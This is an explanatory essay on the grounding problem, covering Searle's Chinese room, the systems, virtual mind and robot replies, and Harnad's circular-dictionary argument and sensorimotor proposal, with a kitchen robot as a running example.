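# Can Robots and Other Machines Understand Language and Objects? The Grounding Problem

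## What does it mean to say that a machine understands?

The grounding problem is the question of how the words, symbols or numbers inside a machine could be about things in the world, when the machine operates on them only by their form. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of the symbols in a rule-based program, the kind common in his day, could belong to the program itself and not only to the people who read its output. He built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The question has since returned in a new form with neural networks that write text and steer robot arms.

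Suppose a person says "Hand me the red cup" to a robot with a camera and one arm, and the robot hands it over. To have understood the words, the robot would seem to need to connect "red" with a colour and "cup" with a kind of object, and to take the sentence as a request from the speaker. Understanding the cup itself is separate, since a machine could define "cup" flawlessly and still spill one, or handle cups skilfully without knowing any language. It would involve some grasp of the fact that cups contain liquid, spill when they tip and break when they fall.

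### Four claims about the same robot

Someone who says the robot understood might mean that it did the right thing, that one of its internal states was about the cup, that it understood the request, or that it was conscious of understanding. People often shift from one of these claims to another, though each needs its own evidence.

Right behaviour is the easiest to check and to overrate. If the cup was the only red object on the table, a program that reaches for the largest red patch would have succeeded too. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat success on a task as at best defeasible evidence of competence, which further facts can overturn. The test items may have been in a system's training data, or the system may rely on a superficial pattern that happens to go with the right answers. Putting a red bowl and a blue cup on the table would expose the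 red-patch program. Failure is also inconclusive, since a robot may identify the right cup and then drop it because its gripper is slippery.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block illustrated the gap between behaviour and competence with an extreme example. He imagined a machine, "Blockhead", that holds intelligent conversations by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges for a matching reply. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But the example explains why many researchers want to study a machine's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

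They might find a pattern of numbers inside the robot that appears when a cup is in view and guides the arm towards it. That would be some reason to say the pattern is about cups, but it would not show that the robot understands anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have internal states about the world, though they think such states are probably not enough for understanding, knowledge or agency. Similarly, some cells in the human visual cortex respond to edges and pass that information to other parts of the brain, but nobody thinks a single cell understands edges.

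How much more understanding requires is hard to say, partly because researchers in different disciplines use the word in different senses. One common expectation is that related abilities come together. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul", for example, also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this feature of language and thought systematicity. The philosopher Gareth Evans formulated a related condition for concepts, the generality constraint. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states it, a system that can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to represent *a* as G or *b* as F. Many theorists think meeting this condition is enough to have a concept. A robot that handles "the red cup" and "the blue bowl" but fails at "the blue cup" does not meet it.

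A further claim is that the robot is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like for the robot to grasp the request, as there is for a person when a puzzling sentence suddenly makes sense. Philosophers dispute whether understanding is possible without any experience, and the robot's ability to hand someone a cup safely does little to settle the question.

### Meaning, reference and aboutness

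The *meaning* of a word is roughly what someone who understands it grasps. *Reference* is a narrower notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines as a relation between representational tokens, such as names, concepts or mental maps, and objects or properties. In the kitchen, "red" stands for a colour, and "the red cup" picks out one object on the table, although philosophers disagree about whether phrases of the form "the so-and-so" strictly refer.

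Two expressions can refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. "The red cup" and "the cup Maria bought in Lisbon" may pick out the same object, yet a robot might be able to act on only one of the phrases. The classic example is Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. A person can use both names competently and still need astronomy to learn that they name one planet. This is a difficulty for the view, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that a name's meaning is simply the thing it names, because "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would then mean no more than "Venus is Venus".

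Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for aboutness, the power of minds and mental states to be about things, properties and states of affairs. Despite the name, an intention is only one of many states that have it, along with beliefs, hopes and loves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. An intention to pick up the cup is about the cup, and so is the belief that its rim is chipped. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, later remarked on how odd this relation is. A hand can touch a cup only if the cup exists, but a person can want or look for a cup that broke last week. If some state of the robot directs its search for that broken cup, the same puzzle arises for the robot.

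Brentano also held that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, have intentionality. If he was right, a robot with states about cups would have a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether the states of language models are about the world, and leave open whether the models have any mental properties.

A shopping list with "red cup" on it is about a cup because people write and read such lists. Harnad calls this kind of meaning *extrinsic* and describes it as parasitic on the meanings in our heads. A state has *intrinsic meaning* if it has that meaning whether or not anyone outside the system interprets it. A person's thought about the cup is the usual example. Whether the robot's states have intrinsic meaning depends on whether the code that was active as it reached out would still be about the cup if nobody were left to interpret it.

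Writers use "intrinsic meaning" in slightly different ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière count the sentences people utter as intrinsically meaningful, even though those sentences get their meaning from the speakers' thoughts. Their example of merely extrinsic meaning is a word that ants happen to trace in the sand.

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can misrepresent it. Cognitive scientists use representations to explain how something outside a system can guide what the system does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a pedestrian who plans to step aside for an approaching taxi. A mental state with the taxi as its *content* links the taxi in the street to the plan in the pedestrian's head. Similarly, if the robot had an internal state whose content was the cup, that state would link the cup to the movement of the arm.

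The possibility of error is an important part of this definition. If a hidden red lamp shines on a white cup, a robot whose state represents a red cup has made a mistake. If a state simply meant whatever caused it, the robot's state would mean "a red cup, or a white cup under a red lamp", and it could never be wrong. The state also has to represent the cup on the table, even though the pattern of light in the camera is a more immediate cause of the state. Many theorists add that something must use the representation. A forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses the rings, so on this view they represent nothing to the tree. Theories differ on how a state comes to have one content and not another.

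### How three kinds of machine work

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, developed at MIT in 1968, is a standard example of a rule-based program. It took typed English about a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls, moved the objects on command and described where they were. Parsing rules broke down sentences such as "Pick up a big red block". Inference rules derived unstated facts, such as a block's location after a move, and action rules updated the record of the scene. Winograd also wrote in axioms, such as that no two blocks can be in the same place, so that the program would reject impossible readings of a sentence. A kitchen version might store the strings RED(c1), CUP(c1) and ON(c1, table). Given a request for the red cup, it would search for an item listed under both RED and CUP, find c1, and issue the command GIVE(c1, speaker).

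Such a program is a *symbol system*, which Harnad defines by eight conditions. Together they require physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, some simple and some composite, and explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, that combine and recombine these tokens purely by shape. The whole system must also allow a consistent interpretation. Because the rules ignore what the tokens mean, the kitchen program will run exactly as before if you replace CUP with G47 throughout, in both the word list and the rules. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, but it is not a symbol system because it contains no written rule to that effect and no parts that could recombine to form a different rule.

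A *language model* is a neural network, which consists of many simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. It has no hand-written rules about cups. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows how one method keeps "beautiful" whole but splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". The model then turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts.

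An older method, which simply counts neighbouring words, makes it easier to see why. In the textbook's illustration, the vector for "cherry" has 442 in the column for "pie" and 2 in the column for "computer". "Strawberry" has a similar profile, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

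It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

One vector per word is too crude, because "bank" means one thing beside "withdraw" and another beside "river". Current models therefore revise each vector, layer by layer, in the light of the other words in the text, through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" to "it". At the end the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

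P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If the text is "She drank her tea from a cup" and the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6, whereas a probability of 0.8 would make it about 0.2. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over text that often totals trillions of words.

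A language model trained only to predict words continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Some people infer that the finished model merely predicts words because it was trained to predict them. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later training, and the objective used to train a network does not fully describe what the network does.

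Vision-language models extend the method to pictures. Some learn to judge whether an image and a caption belong together, which brings the vector for a photograph of a red cup close to the vector for the words "a red cup".

In many robots, a *policy* determines the movements. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, π(s) → a, from the state *s* that the system observes to the next action *a*. For the kitchen robot, *s* might consist of the camera image, the angles of the arm's joints and the words of the request, while *a* is a small movement of the arm or gripper. The robot makes the movement, takes a new image and applies the function again, until the cup is in the person's hand. The loop doesn't require a stored sentence about cups or a written plan.

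Engineers can train a policy on demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm through the task many times. Training reduces the difference between the policy's movements and the person's. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead tries actions and receives a numerical reward when the outcome is good. This is practical because recognising a good result is usually easier than specifying the right action for every situation, but it is difficult to work out which of many earlier movements led to the reward. A *vision-language-action model* is a network that learns from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

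### Five senses of "grounding"

Researchers apply the word "grounding" to several quite different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, which the table illustrates with the cup.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing or property in the world that it stands for | The robot's internal state for the red cup, and the actual cup on the table |
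| Sensorimotor | A word and the perceptions and actions that go with it in the same system | "Cup", the look of a cup and the movement of grasping one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup", "saucer" and "drink" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of an expression and another's | The robot asks "The one with the handle?" and the person says yes |
| Epistemic | A word and information in a knowledge base | The robot looks up "cup" in a household database and finds which shelf it belongs on |

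These senses of "grounding" come from different fields. Psychologists who think that concepts draw on perception and movement write about sensorimotor grounding. Relational grounding goes back to the linguist Barbara Partee, who described how people learn part of a word's meaning by accepting sentences such as "bachelors are unmarried males". Researchers who study conversation use "grounding" for what speakers do to reach a shared understanding, such as asking the other person to repeat a garbled remark. Epistemic grounding is the most modest of the five. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had it because it took a patient's symptoms, searched a store of rules and facts about blood infections, and suggested a diagnosis.

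Two people can disagree about whether a system is "grounded" and both be right if they use the word in different senses. A text-only chatbot that retrieves facts about cups from a database has epistemic grounding, but it lacks sensorimotor grounding because it has no camera or arm. In his paper, Harnad asked how symbols connect with the things they stand for, which is a question about referential grounding. He proposed a sensorimotor answer, which was to tie the symbols to representations that come from the senses.

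## Why might manipulating symbols not be enough for understanding?

Harnad's question about how symbols connect with things grew out of Searle's argument about a man who answers questions in a language he doesn't know. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the argument against what he called *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands because of that program. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

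Searle's main example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In one story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers will say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle thought his argument would work equally well against SHRDLU, the program that moved simulated blocks, or any other program.

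### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. Then they pass him a third batch, with further rules about which characters to send back. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. Under one rule, he might copy the squiggle on page 900 whenever one mark appears in the second batch and another in the third. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and read what he sends back as answers.

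They also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Suppose the rules are so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Someone who saw only the answers would think the person in the room was fluent in both languages. But Searle knows the English story is about a hamburger, and he has no idea what the Chinese story is about.

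The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, by the philosopher David Cole, reconstructs the argument with two premises. Dividing it more finely brings out an assumption that many of Searle's critics reject, which is premise 4 here:

1. If strong AI is true, there could be a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could run that program by following its rules.
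3. The man would still not understand Chinese.
4. Nothing else would understand Chinese as a result of his running it.
5. So running the program does not guarantee an understanding of Chinese, and strong AI is false.

Searle draws a conclusion about all programs because his argument doesn't depend on the details of the rules. The man could follow a better program than Schank's. To follow a modern language model, he would have to multiply and add very long lists of numbers. This would take him an extremely long time, but he would learn no more Chinese than he did by following Schank's program.

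It may seem odd that one man's ignorance could tell us anything about computers. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, traces the connection to the idea that software is independent of hardware. The same program can run on very different machines, and if understanding consists in running it, the differences between those machines cannot matter. Strong AI therefore implies, for some program P:

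for every x, if x runs P, then x understands Chinese

A single system that runs program P without understanding Chinese would refute the claim that every system running P understands it. Normally nobody can look inside another system to check whether it has a mind. Searle gets around this by becoming the system himself and reporting what he finds, which Harnad calls "Searle's Periscope".

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted human brains as machines. He attributed the brain's understanding to its causal powers instead of to any program it runs.

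### Could something other than the man understand?

Many critics accept that the man understands no Chinese but deny premise 4, that nothing else does. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stores of characters and the scratch paper. He does the job of a computer's central processor, and the defenders of strong AI claimed that the whole system would understand Chinese, not the processor by itself.

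Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the characters, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, but he still cannot tell the Chinese word for "hamburger" from the word for "bicycle". Searle argues that the system cannot understand Chinese if the man doesn't, because it is just a part of him.

Some defenders replied that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if input, processing and output were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too. This is a weak comparison, because nobody can interpret the workings of a stomach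 as a sensible conversation about restaurants. Searle could answer that such an interpretation exists only in the minds of the people who make it. He may be right, but he would need to argue for this separately, since defenders of the systems reply think the Chinese subsystem's understanding doesn't depend on how other people interpret it.

The philosophers John Haugeland and Jack Copeland objected that the ignorance of whoever carries out a program shows nothing about what the program creates. In a review of *Views into the Chinese Room*, a 2002 essay collection, Rapaport reports Haugeland's complaint that Searle merely asks what it would be like to be a mind's central processor. Haugeland finds neither the question nor its answer very interesting and accuses Searle of confusing a part with the whole.

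Copeland illustrates the point with a clerk at a large organisation. The clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, but it does not follow that the organisation has none. Damper objects in *The Chinese Room Argument* that the analogy is poor, because company law creates organisations that can own things, and no law creates minds. But Copeland needs the example only to show that an inference from part to whole can fail, and he takes no position on whether the room understands.

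In the memorised version, Searle instead infers that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man himself does not. Copeland thinks this inference fails too. Parts of our brains may solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. In a more fanciful example, AI researchers secretly take over part of a man's brain and use it to solve equations he has never heard of. Damper finds this wildly implausible, but an implausible case can still be a counterexample to the general principle that no part of a person can do what the person cannot. Searle would have to show that understanding, unlike solving equations, is something a part of a person can have only if the whole person has it.

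The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a similar complaint in an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Searle had objected that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that no one had said they did, since the relevant powers belong to the whole system.

### One program, two people

The *virtual mind reply* also denies premise 4, but its defenders do not say that the system itself understands. They argue that running a program can create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the system. Similarly, a game console can run a character who is brave and speaks only Chinese, though the console itself is not brave. John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, suggested something similar in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man who memorises the rules Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy agreed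 that Mr. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but said that Dr. Jekyll might if the process met certain other conditions for understanding.

Cole developed the reply by asking what a conversation with the room would be like. Schank's program answered a few questions about restaurants, but a native speaker can also answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" If the room answers these convincingly, the answers will not be Searle's own. He might be tall and have eaten toast, while the answers describe a short person who had noodles. His beliefs, memories and personality do not affect the answers, because he is just following the rules.

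Cole then imagines a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers reveal different memories and opinions from the Korean ones, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. If both were minds, they could not be the same mind, because one knows Korean and the other doesn't. They could not both be the man in the room either, since two things identical to him would be identical to each other. Cole concludes that if running the program produced any understanding, it would belong to someone other than the man.

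A novelist can write two characters with different memories without either becoming a real person. So Cole's case does not show that the room contains two minds besides Searle's, or even one. But it does weaken Searle's evidence. If a mind in the room that understands Chinese would be someone other than Searle, we should expect him not to notice it whether or not it exists.

In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, an electronic debate that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues published in 1992, the computer scientist Donald Perlis accused Searle of begging the question on this point. Strong AI is the view that low-level processes with no understanding of their own can produce a mind at a higher level. Searle puts himself at the low level, reports that he understands nothing, and denies without argument that there is a mind at any other level.

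Harnad answered that the argument counts against an apparently plausible theory by showing that it has an implausible consequence, and was never meant as a proof. We have no proof that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, but we are right to think it doesn't. He saw the virtual mind as an illusion that arises when people interpret symbols as meaningful and then forget that the interpretation is theirs. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose also found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his consciousness.

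Perlis agreed that strong AI might be implausible, but pointed out that implausible things can be true. He also thought the Chinese room argument didn't make it any less plausible, since anyone who found it incredible that a man following rules could produce a second mind would already have found it incredible that a computer could produce a mind.

### Does the man run the program, and would he know if he understood?

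Other critics question what Searle says about the man. Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist, rejects premise 2, that the man could run the program. When a rule enters a computer's processor, it puts the machine into a state that causes the right changes, but the man has to read the rule and decide to follow it, and he can stop at any time. Hayes compares him to a programmer who works through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake. Hayes concedes that the man would be running the program if he had somehow absorbed the rules so completely that they ran automatically. But then the process would have to take over his speech, hearing and attention, and it would be natural to describe him as having a split personality.

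Harnad thinks this is special pleading. The appeal of strong AI was that it doesn't matter what carries out the program, so its defenders cannot object when a man does. Hayes can reply that he cares only whether something runs the program, not what it is made of. But he would still have to explain why a perfectly obedient man who never takes a nap isn't running it. The philosopher Ned Block, who also took part in the debate, saw no reason why a program carried out by a conscious person would not really be running.

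Premise 3, that the man would not understand Chinese, looks safer, but it rests on his own report. The philosopher Larry Hauser argued in the 2002 collection that people can understand something without feeling that they do. Rapaport gives the example of a beginner in a foreign language who struggles to work out each reply. The beginner may deny understanding the language when a native speaker would say that he does, and Rapaport would side with the native speaker. However, the beginner usually knows that he is talking about a hamburger. The man in the room doesn't, and it is hard to see in what sense he could understand the story without knowing that.

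Damper worries more generally that we may have no idea what it would be like to memorise a program that can hold a conversation in Chinese, because nobody has ever done it and the task is far beyond human abilities. As a child he learned multiplication tables by rote, and he felt that he understood multiplication only after using them for a while. Searle says confidently that running the memorised program would be like shuffling squiggles. He may be right, but his confidence comes from imagining a much smaller task.

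Harnad defends the man's testimony by arguing that understanding a language means consciously understanding it, so a person who understood one would almost certainly notice. Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding and intentionality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not directly support the conclusions about consciousness he later drew from it. Someone who thinks understanding can occur without consciousness has less reason to treat the man's testimony as conclusive.

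### How do we know that other people understand?

We cannot look into other people's minds, so we judge that they understand Chinese largely from what they say and do. According to the *other minds reply*, we should judge a computer by the same standard if it behaves equally well. The reply casts doubt on premises 3 and 4 together because, on this view, the room's fluent answers are evidence that something in the room understands.

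Searle dismissed this in a few lines. He wrote that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that understanding cannot just be computation with the right output, since the room has both without any understanding. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that understanding is simply producing the right replies, but not to someone who treats the replies as evidence of understanding, as we treat a fever as evidence of an infection even though it can have other causes. Hauser adds that whether a computer thinks is itself a question about other minds, so Searle can hardly set such questions aside as irrelevant.

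Searle says that if a robot behaved just like a human being, he would assume it had a mind until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He has a further reason to assume that apes and dogs have minds, because they are made of similar stuff to us. But finding a program in the robot would be a reason to drop the assumption only if programs cannot produce understanding, which is the point in dispute. Learning which neurons produce a friend's speech would not make anyone doubt that the friend understood it.

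### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion in 1990 but asked instead how a symbol could mean anything to the system that uses it. The Chinese room meets all eight of his conditions for a symbol system. The characters on the slips are its tokens, the rulebook is also made of printed tokens, and the Chinese speakers outside can interpret the whole exchange as a conversation.

The meaning of a symbol system's output is extrinsic because it comes from the reader's interpretation, as it does with a book. But when the output can be read so consistently as sensible remarks, it is hard not to credit the system with meaning them. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, because he thought their patterns of connections do not combine and recombine according to formal rules. His definition therefore does not automatically cover language models, although Searle's argument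 applies to anything that runs a program.

Harnad illustrates the problem by asking us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of meaningless characters we look up leads only to more meaningless characters, so we never learn what anything means. A four-word dictionary works the same way. The first two columns of this table contain the whole dictionary, and the other two show ways of reading it.

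| Word | Definition | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAV | ZUM LIR | up: opposite-of down | husband: spouse-of wife |
| LIR | PEB KAV | down: reverse-of up | wife: partner-of husband |
| ZUM | PEB | opposite-of: reverse-of | spouse-of: partner-of |
| PEB | ZUM | reverse-of: opposite-of | partner-of: spouse-of |

Suppose you look up KAV in a dictionary and find ZUM LIR. The entry for LIR is PEB KAV, which takes you back to KAV. ZUM leads to PEB, and PEB leads back to ZUM. You could memorize all four entries and correctly answer "ZUM LIR" when asked to define KAV, but you still wouldn't know whether you were talking about directions or marriages. Even if you knew the words were about directions, you couldn't tell whether KAV meant "up" and LIR "down", or the reverse.

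Harnad thinks the task is hard but not hopeless for someone who already speaks a language. An English speaker might notice that KAV and LIR behave like a pair of opposites, and then try pairs of English words. A larger dictionary would help, because each new entry would rule out some readings. Cryptologists decipher ancient languages in a similar way, using word frequencies and guesses about what people in that culture were likely to write. But they can do this only because they already know a language and something about the world.

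In Harnad's other version, someone has to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. He thinks this is impossible, and that it is closer to the situation of a program that has only symbols. The learner has no words like "up" and "husband" to try out on the entries, and no experience of directions or marriages to connect with them. Harnad adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would make no difference. He gives no separate argument for this, and it is the most disputable part of his case. A large body of text contains far more structure than four circular definitions, and it might allow only one sensible reading. Harnad would presumably reply that a reading helps only someone who can already think about the things it mentions.

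He did not think this was a problem for every use of computers. An automated dictionary can be useful without understanding its entries. It is a problem for people who want to explain how the human mind works, because the words in our heads do mean something to us. He also suspected that ungrounded programs would perform worse. His example was a program that describes a scene intelligently but turns out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Today's language models would seldom make that mistake, but their success does not answer the dictionary argument, which is about where meaning comes from.

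### How much does the room prove?

The Chinese room argument does not prove that programs cannot produce understanding. Searle needs premise 4, that nothing besides the man comes to understand Chinese, and having the man memorise the rules does not establish it. Harnad, one of Searle's few prominent defenders, concedes that the argument "is not a proof" and calls its conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know. John Preston, who co-edited the 2002 collection, found that after two decades of debate the argument's opponents still agreed little about what was wrong with it.

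In later work Searle said that the argument rests on a simple logical truth, that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it. Syntax here means the rules for handling symbols by their shape, and semantics means what the symbols are about. Searle argues that programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. This argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Everyone can agree that a word's shape is different from its meaning, but the two sides disagreed about whether a physical process that follows the right rules could still give rise to meaning. Rapaport notes that it is not self-contradictory to say it could.

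Searle also argued that simulating something is not the same as producing it. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding would understand anything. Rapaport replies that information is different from rain, since a photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book. Damper gives the example of a computer that simulates the old mechanical controls of a car engine and, by doing so, actually controls the engine. These examples show that some simulations produce the real thing, but they don't show that understanding is more like information or engine control than like rain.

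It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that fluent replies are not enough to show that a machine understands. This requires only that premise 4 *might* be true. If a man following rules could produce perfect Chinese when neither he nor anything else in the room understood it, then perfect Chinese does not prove understanding. Fluent replies could still be good evidence of understanding, especially if nobody can think of a way to produce them without it. Hauser also points out that even refuting strong AI would not show that computers lack understanding. If understanding requires more than running a program, a particular computer might also have whatever else is required.

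The dictionary argument is less vulnerable to the systems and virtual mind replies because it does not depend on anyone's report of what they understand. Even if the room as a whole has its own mind, we can still ask what makes its character for "hamburger" refer to hamburgers, when it has only ever received and sent out characters. Some of Searle's first critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, and Harnad also looked to the senses for the missing connection between symbols and objects.

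## Would a body with senses give a computer's symbols meaning?

Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or because someone described it in terms of things we had seen and eaten. The man in the Chinese room has no such experience to connect with the Chinese word for it. According to the *robot reply*, the solution is to put the computer inside a robot, with a camera and microphone to sense its surroundings and wheels and arms to act on them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea, such a robot could learn as a child does, by seeing and doing.

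People who make the robot reply accept that a computer with only text going in and out would not understand Chinese. Searle took that as a concession, because it means that understanding involves more than running a program. He was right, and the reply gives up strong AI as he defined it. But a robot might still be able to understand.

Searle denied this too, and changed his story to explain why. A tape of binary digits runs into a corner of the room, and the rulebook tells the man how to use the digits along with the Chinese characters. He doesn't know that the digits come from a camera on a robot, or that some of the characters he sends out move its arms. When the camera turns to a hamburger, he only sees the digits change. He has more work to do, but he still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

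### A man in the robot's head

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle about programs but not about robots. In 1980 he argued that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it, and that a connection running through a little man in the robot's head was not the right kind. In Fodor's view, Searle had found one connection that didn't work and wrongly inferred that none would.

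Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so his objection exposes a gap in Searle's argument but doesn't show that a robot would understand anything. He later argued instead that the man isn't running the program, because in a real machine each symbol must directly cause the next step. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Like Hayes, who made a similar objection, Fodor has to explain why a perfectly reliable man would be any worse at running the program than a transistor.

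Other critics thought that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. If you asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it might say that it saw an old friend, while the man inside, asked the same question in English over the telephone, would say that he saw only the walls of his room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, nobody would charge the man with murder. According to the same encyclopedia, the philosopher Margaret Boden called it a "category-mistake" to expect the man to understand. A person's brain makes it possible for them to understand English, but the brain itself doesn't understand English. The man does the job of the robot's brain, so we should expect him not to understand Chinese.

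Boden also denied that programs are pure syntax. An instruction in a running program makes the machine do something, and she thought this gave the program "a toehold in semantics". In the kitchen program, the command GIVE(c1, speaker) starts the arm moving. This toehold is small because it connects the command to the arm but doesn't explain what connects c1 to the cup.

Georges Rey combined the robot reply with the systems reply. A Chinese speaker can see, move and act as well as talk, so a room that only exchanges slips of paper is not equivalent to one. In 2002 he sketched a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, chooses actions to suit its goals, and translates between Chinese and its own internal code. He argued that to explain its behavior, we would have to credit it with the same beliefs and desires as a Chinese speaker. Searle could answer that an explanation may be useful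 without being literally true, but he would then have to explain why we should treat the Chinese speaker's beliefs differently.

Tim Crane argued that if the man memorized the rules, left the room and lived among Chinese people, he would probably soon work out what the symbols meant. This is plausible, but the man can already see and speak English. He would be learning a second language, and Harnad had already accepted that people can do that. Crane's example gives little reason to think that a computer with no language could learn a first one.

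The robot also poses a problem for the argument that made the Chinese room so persuasive. When critics said that the whole system understood, Searle had the man memorise the rulebook, so that nothing was left outside him. The man can't do the same with a camera, because it turns light into electrical signals, a physical process that a person can't carry out by following a program. Harnad makes this point in *Language writ large* (2025), saying that Searle could "become" a chatbot by running its program but could not become a robot. The man with the tape is only part of the robot, so his report covers only that part. Searle may still be right that the robot understands nothing, but he can no longer use the thought experiment to check.

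### From sense impressions to names

Fodor suggested that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad agreed but complained that this didn't explain how to make the connection. Many researchers imagined finishing a symbol system first and then simply plugging in a camera. Harnad thought that picking out the things symbols refer to was most of what a mind has to do, and he proposed a design that starts from the senses and works upwards.

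He began with two abilities. To *discriminate* is to tell whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different they are. To *identify* is to give the same response, such as a name, to every member of a category. You could notice that one of two horses has longer legs without knowing that either is a horse.

Harnad proposed that discrimination relies on *iconic representations*, internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, for example, and the icon preserves that shape. The system needs no inner observer to compare two icons, because it lays one over the other and measures how well they match.

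Icons are no good for identification because there are too many of them. A horse produces a different one each time it turns its head, and the icons of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. The system needs *categorical representations*, which discard most of the icon and keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things they could be confused with. We may be born with detectors for some of these features, but evolution could hardly have prepared us for every category we use, so we must learn most of them. Harnad suggested using a neural network for this job. It would receive icons, output a name for each one, and adjust its connections when feedback showed that the name was wrong.

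The system can now say "horse" when it sees a horse. Harnad didn't think this was enough for the word to mean anything, since so far it is only a label that the system produces on cue. The label becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with others to describe things. These descriptions are his third kind of representation, *symbolic representations*, and his example is

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

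Suppose a system has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. Someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes. At the zoo, a brown pony sets off only its horse detector, and a tiger sets off only its stripe detector. When an animal sets off both, the system can correctly call it a zebra. The word "zebra" has inherited its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad's paper uses this same definition as an example entry in the Chinese dictionary. The entry is useless to someone who knows none of the characters, but someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn a new word from it.

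The example is simplified. A pony in a striped blanket would also set off both detectors, because "&" doesn't require the stripes to be on the animal's coat. A less obvious problem is that the horse detector is supposed to respond only to horses, and a zebra isn't strictly a horse. The example works only because the detector has never had to tell the two apart. Harnad allows for this by treating the features as provisional. They only have to resolve the confusions the learner has encountered so far.

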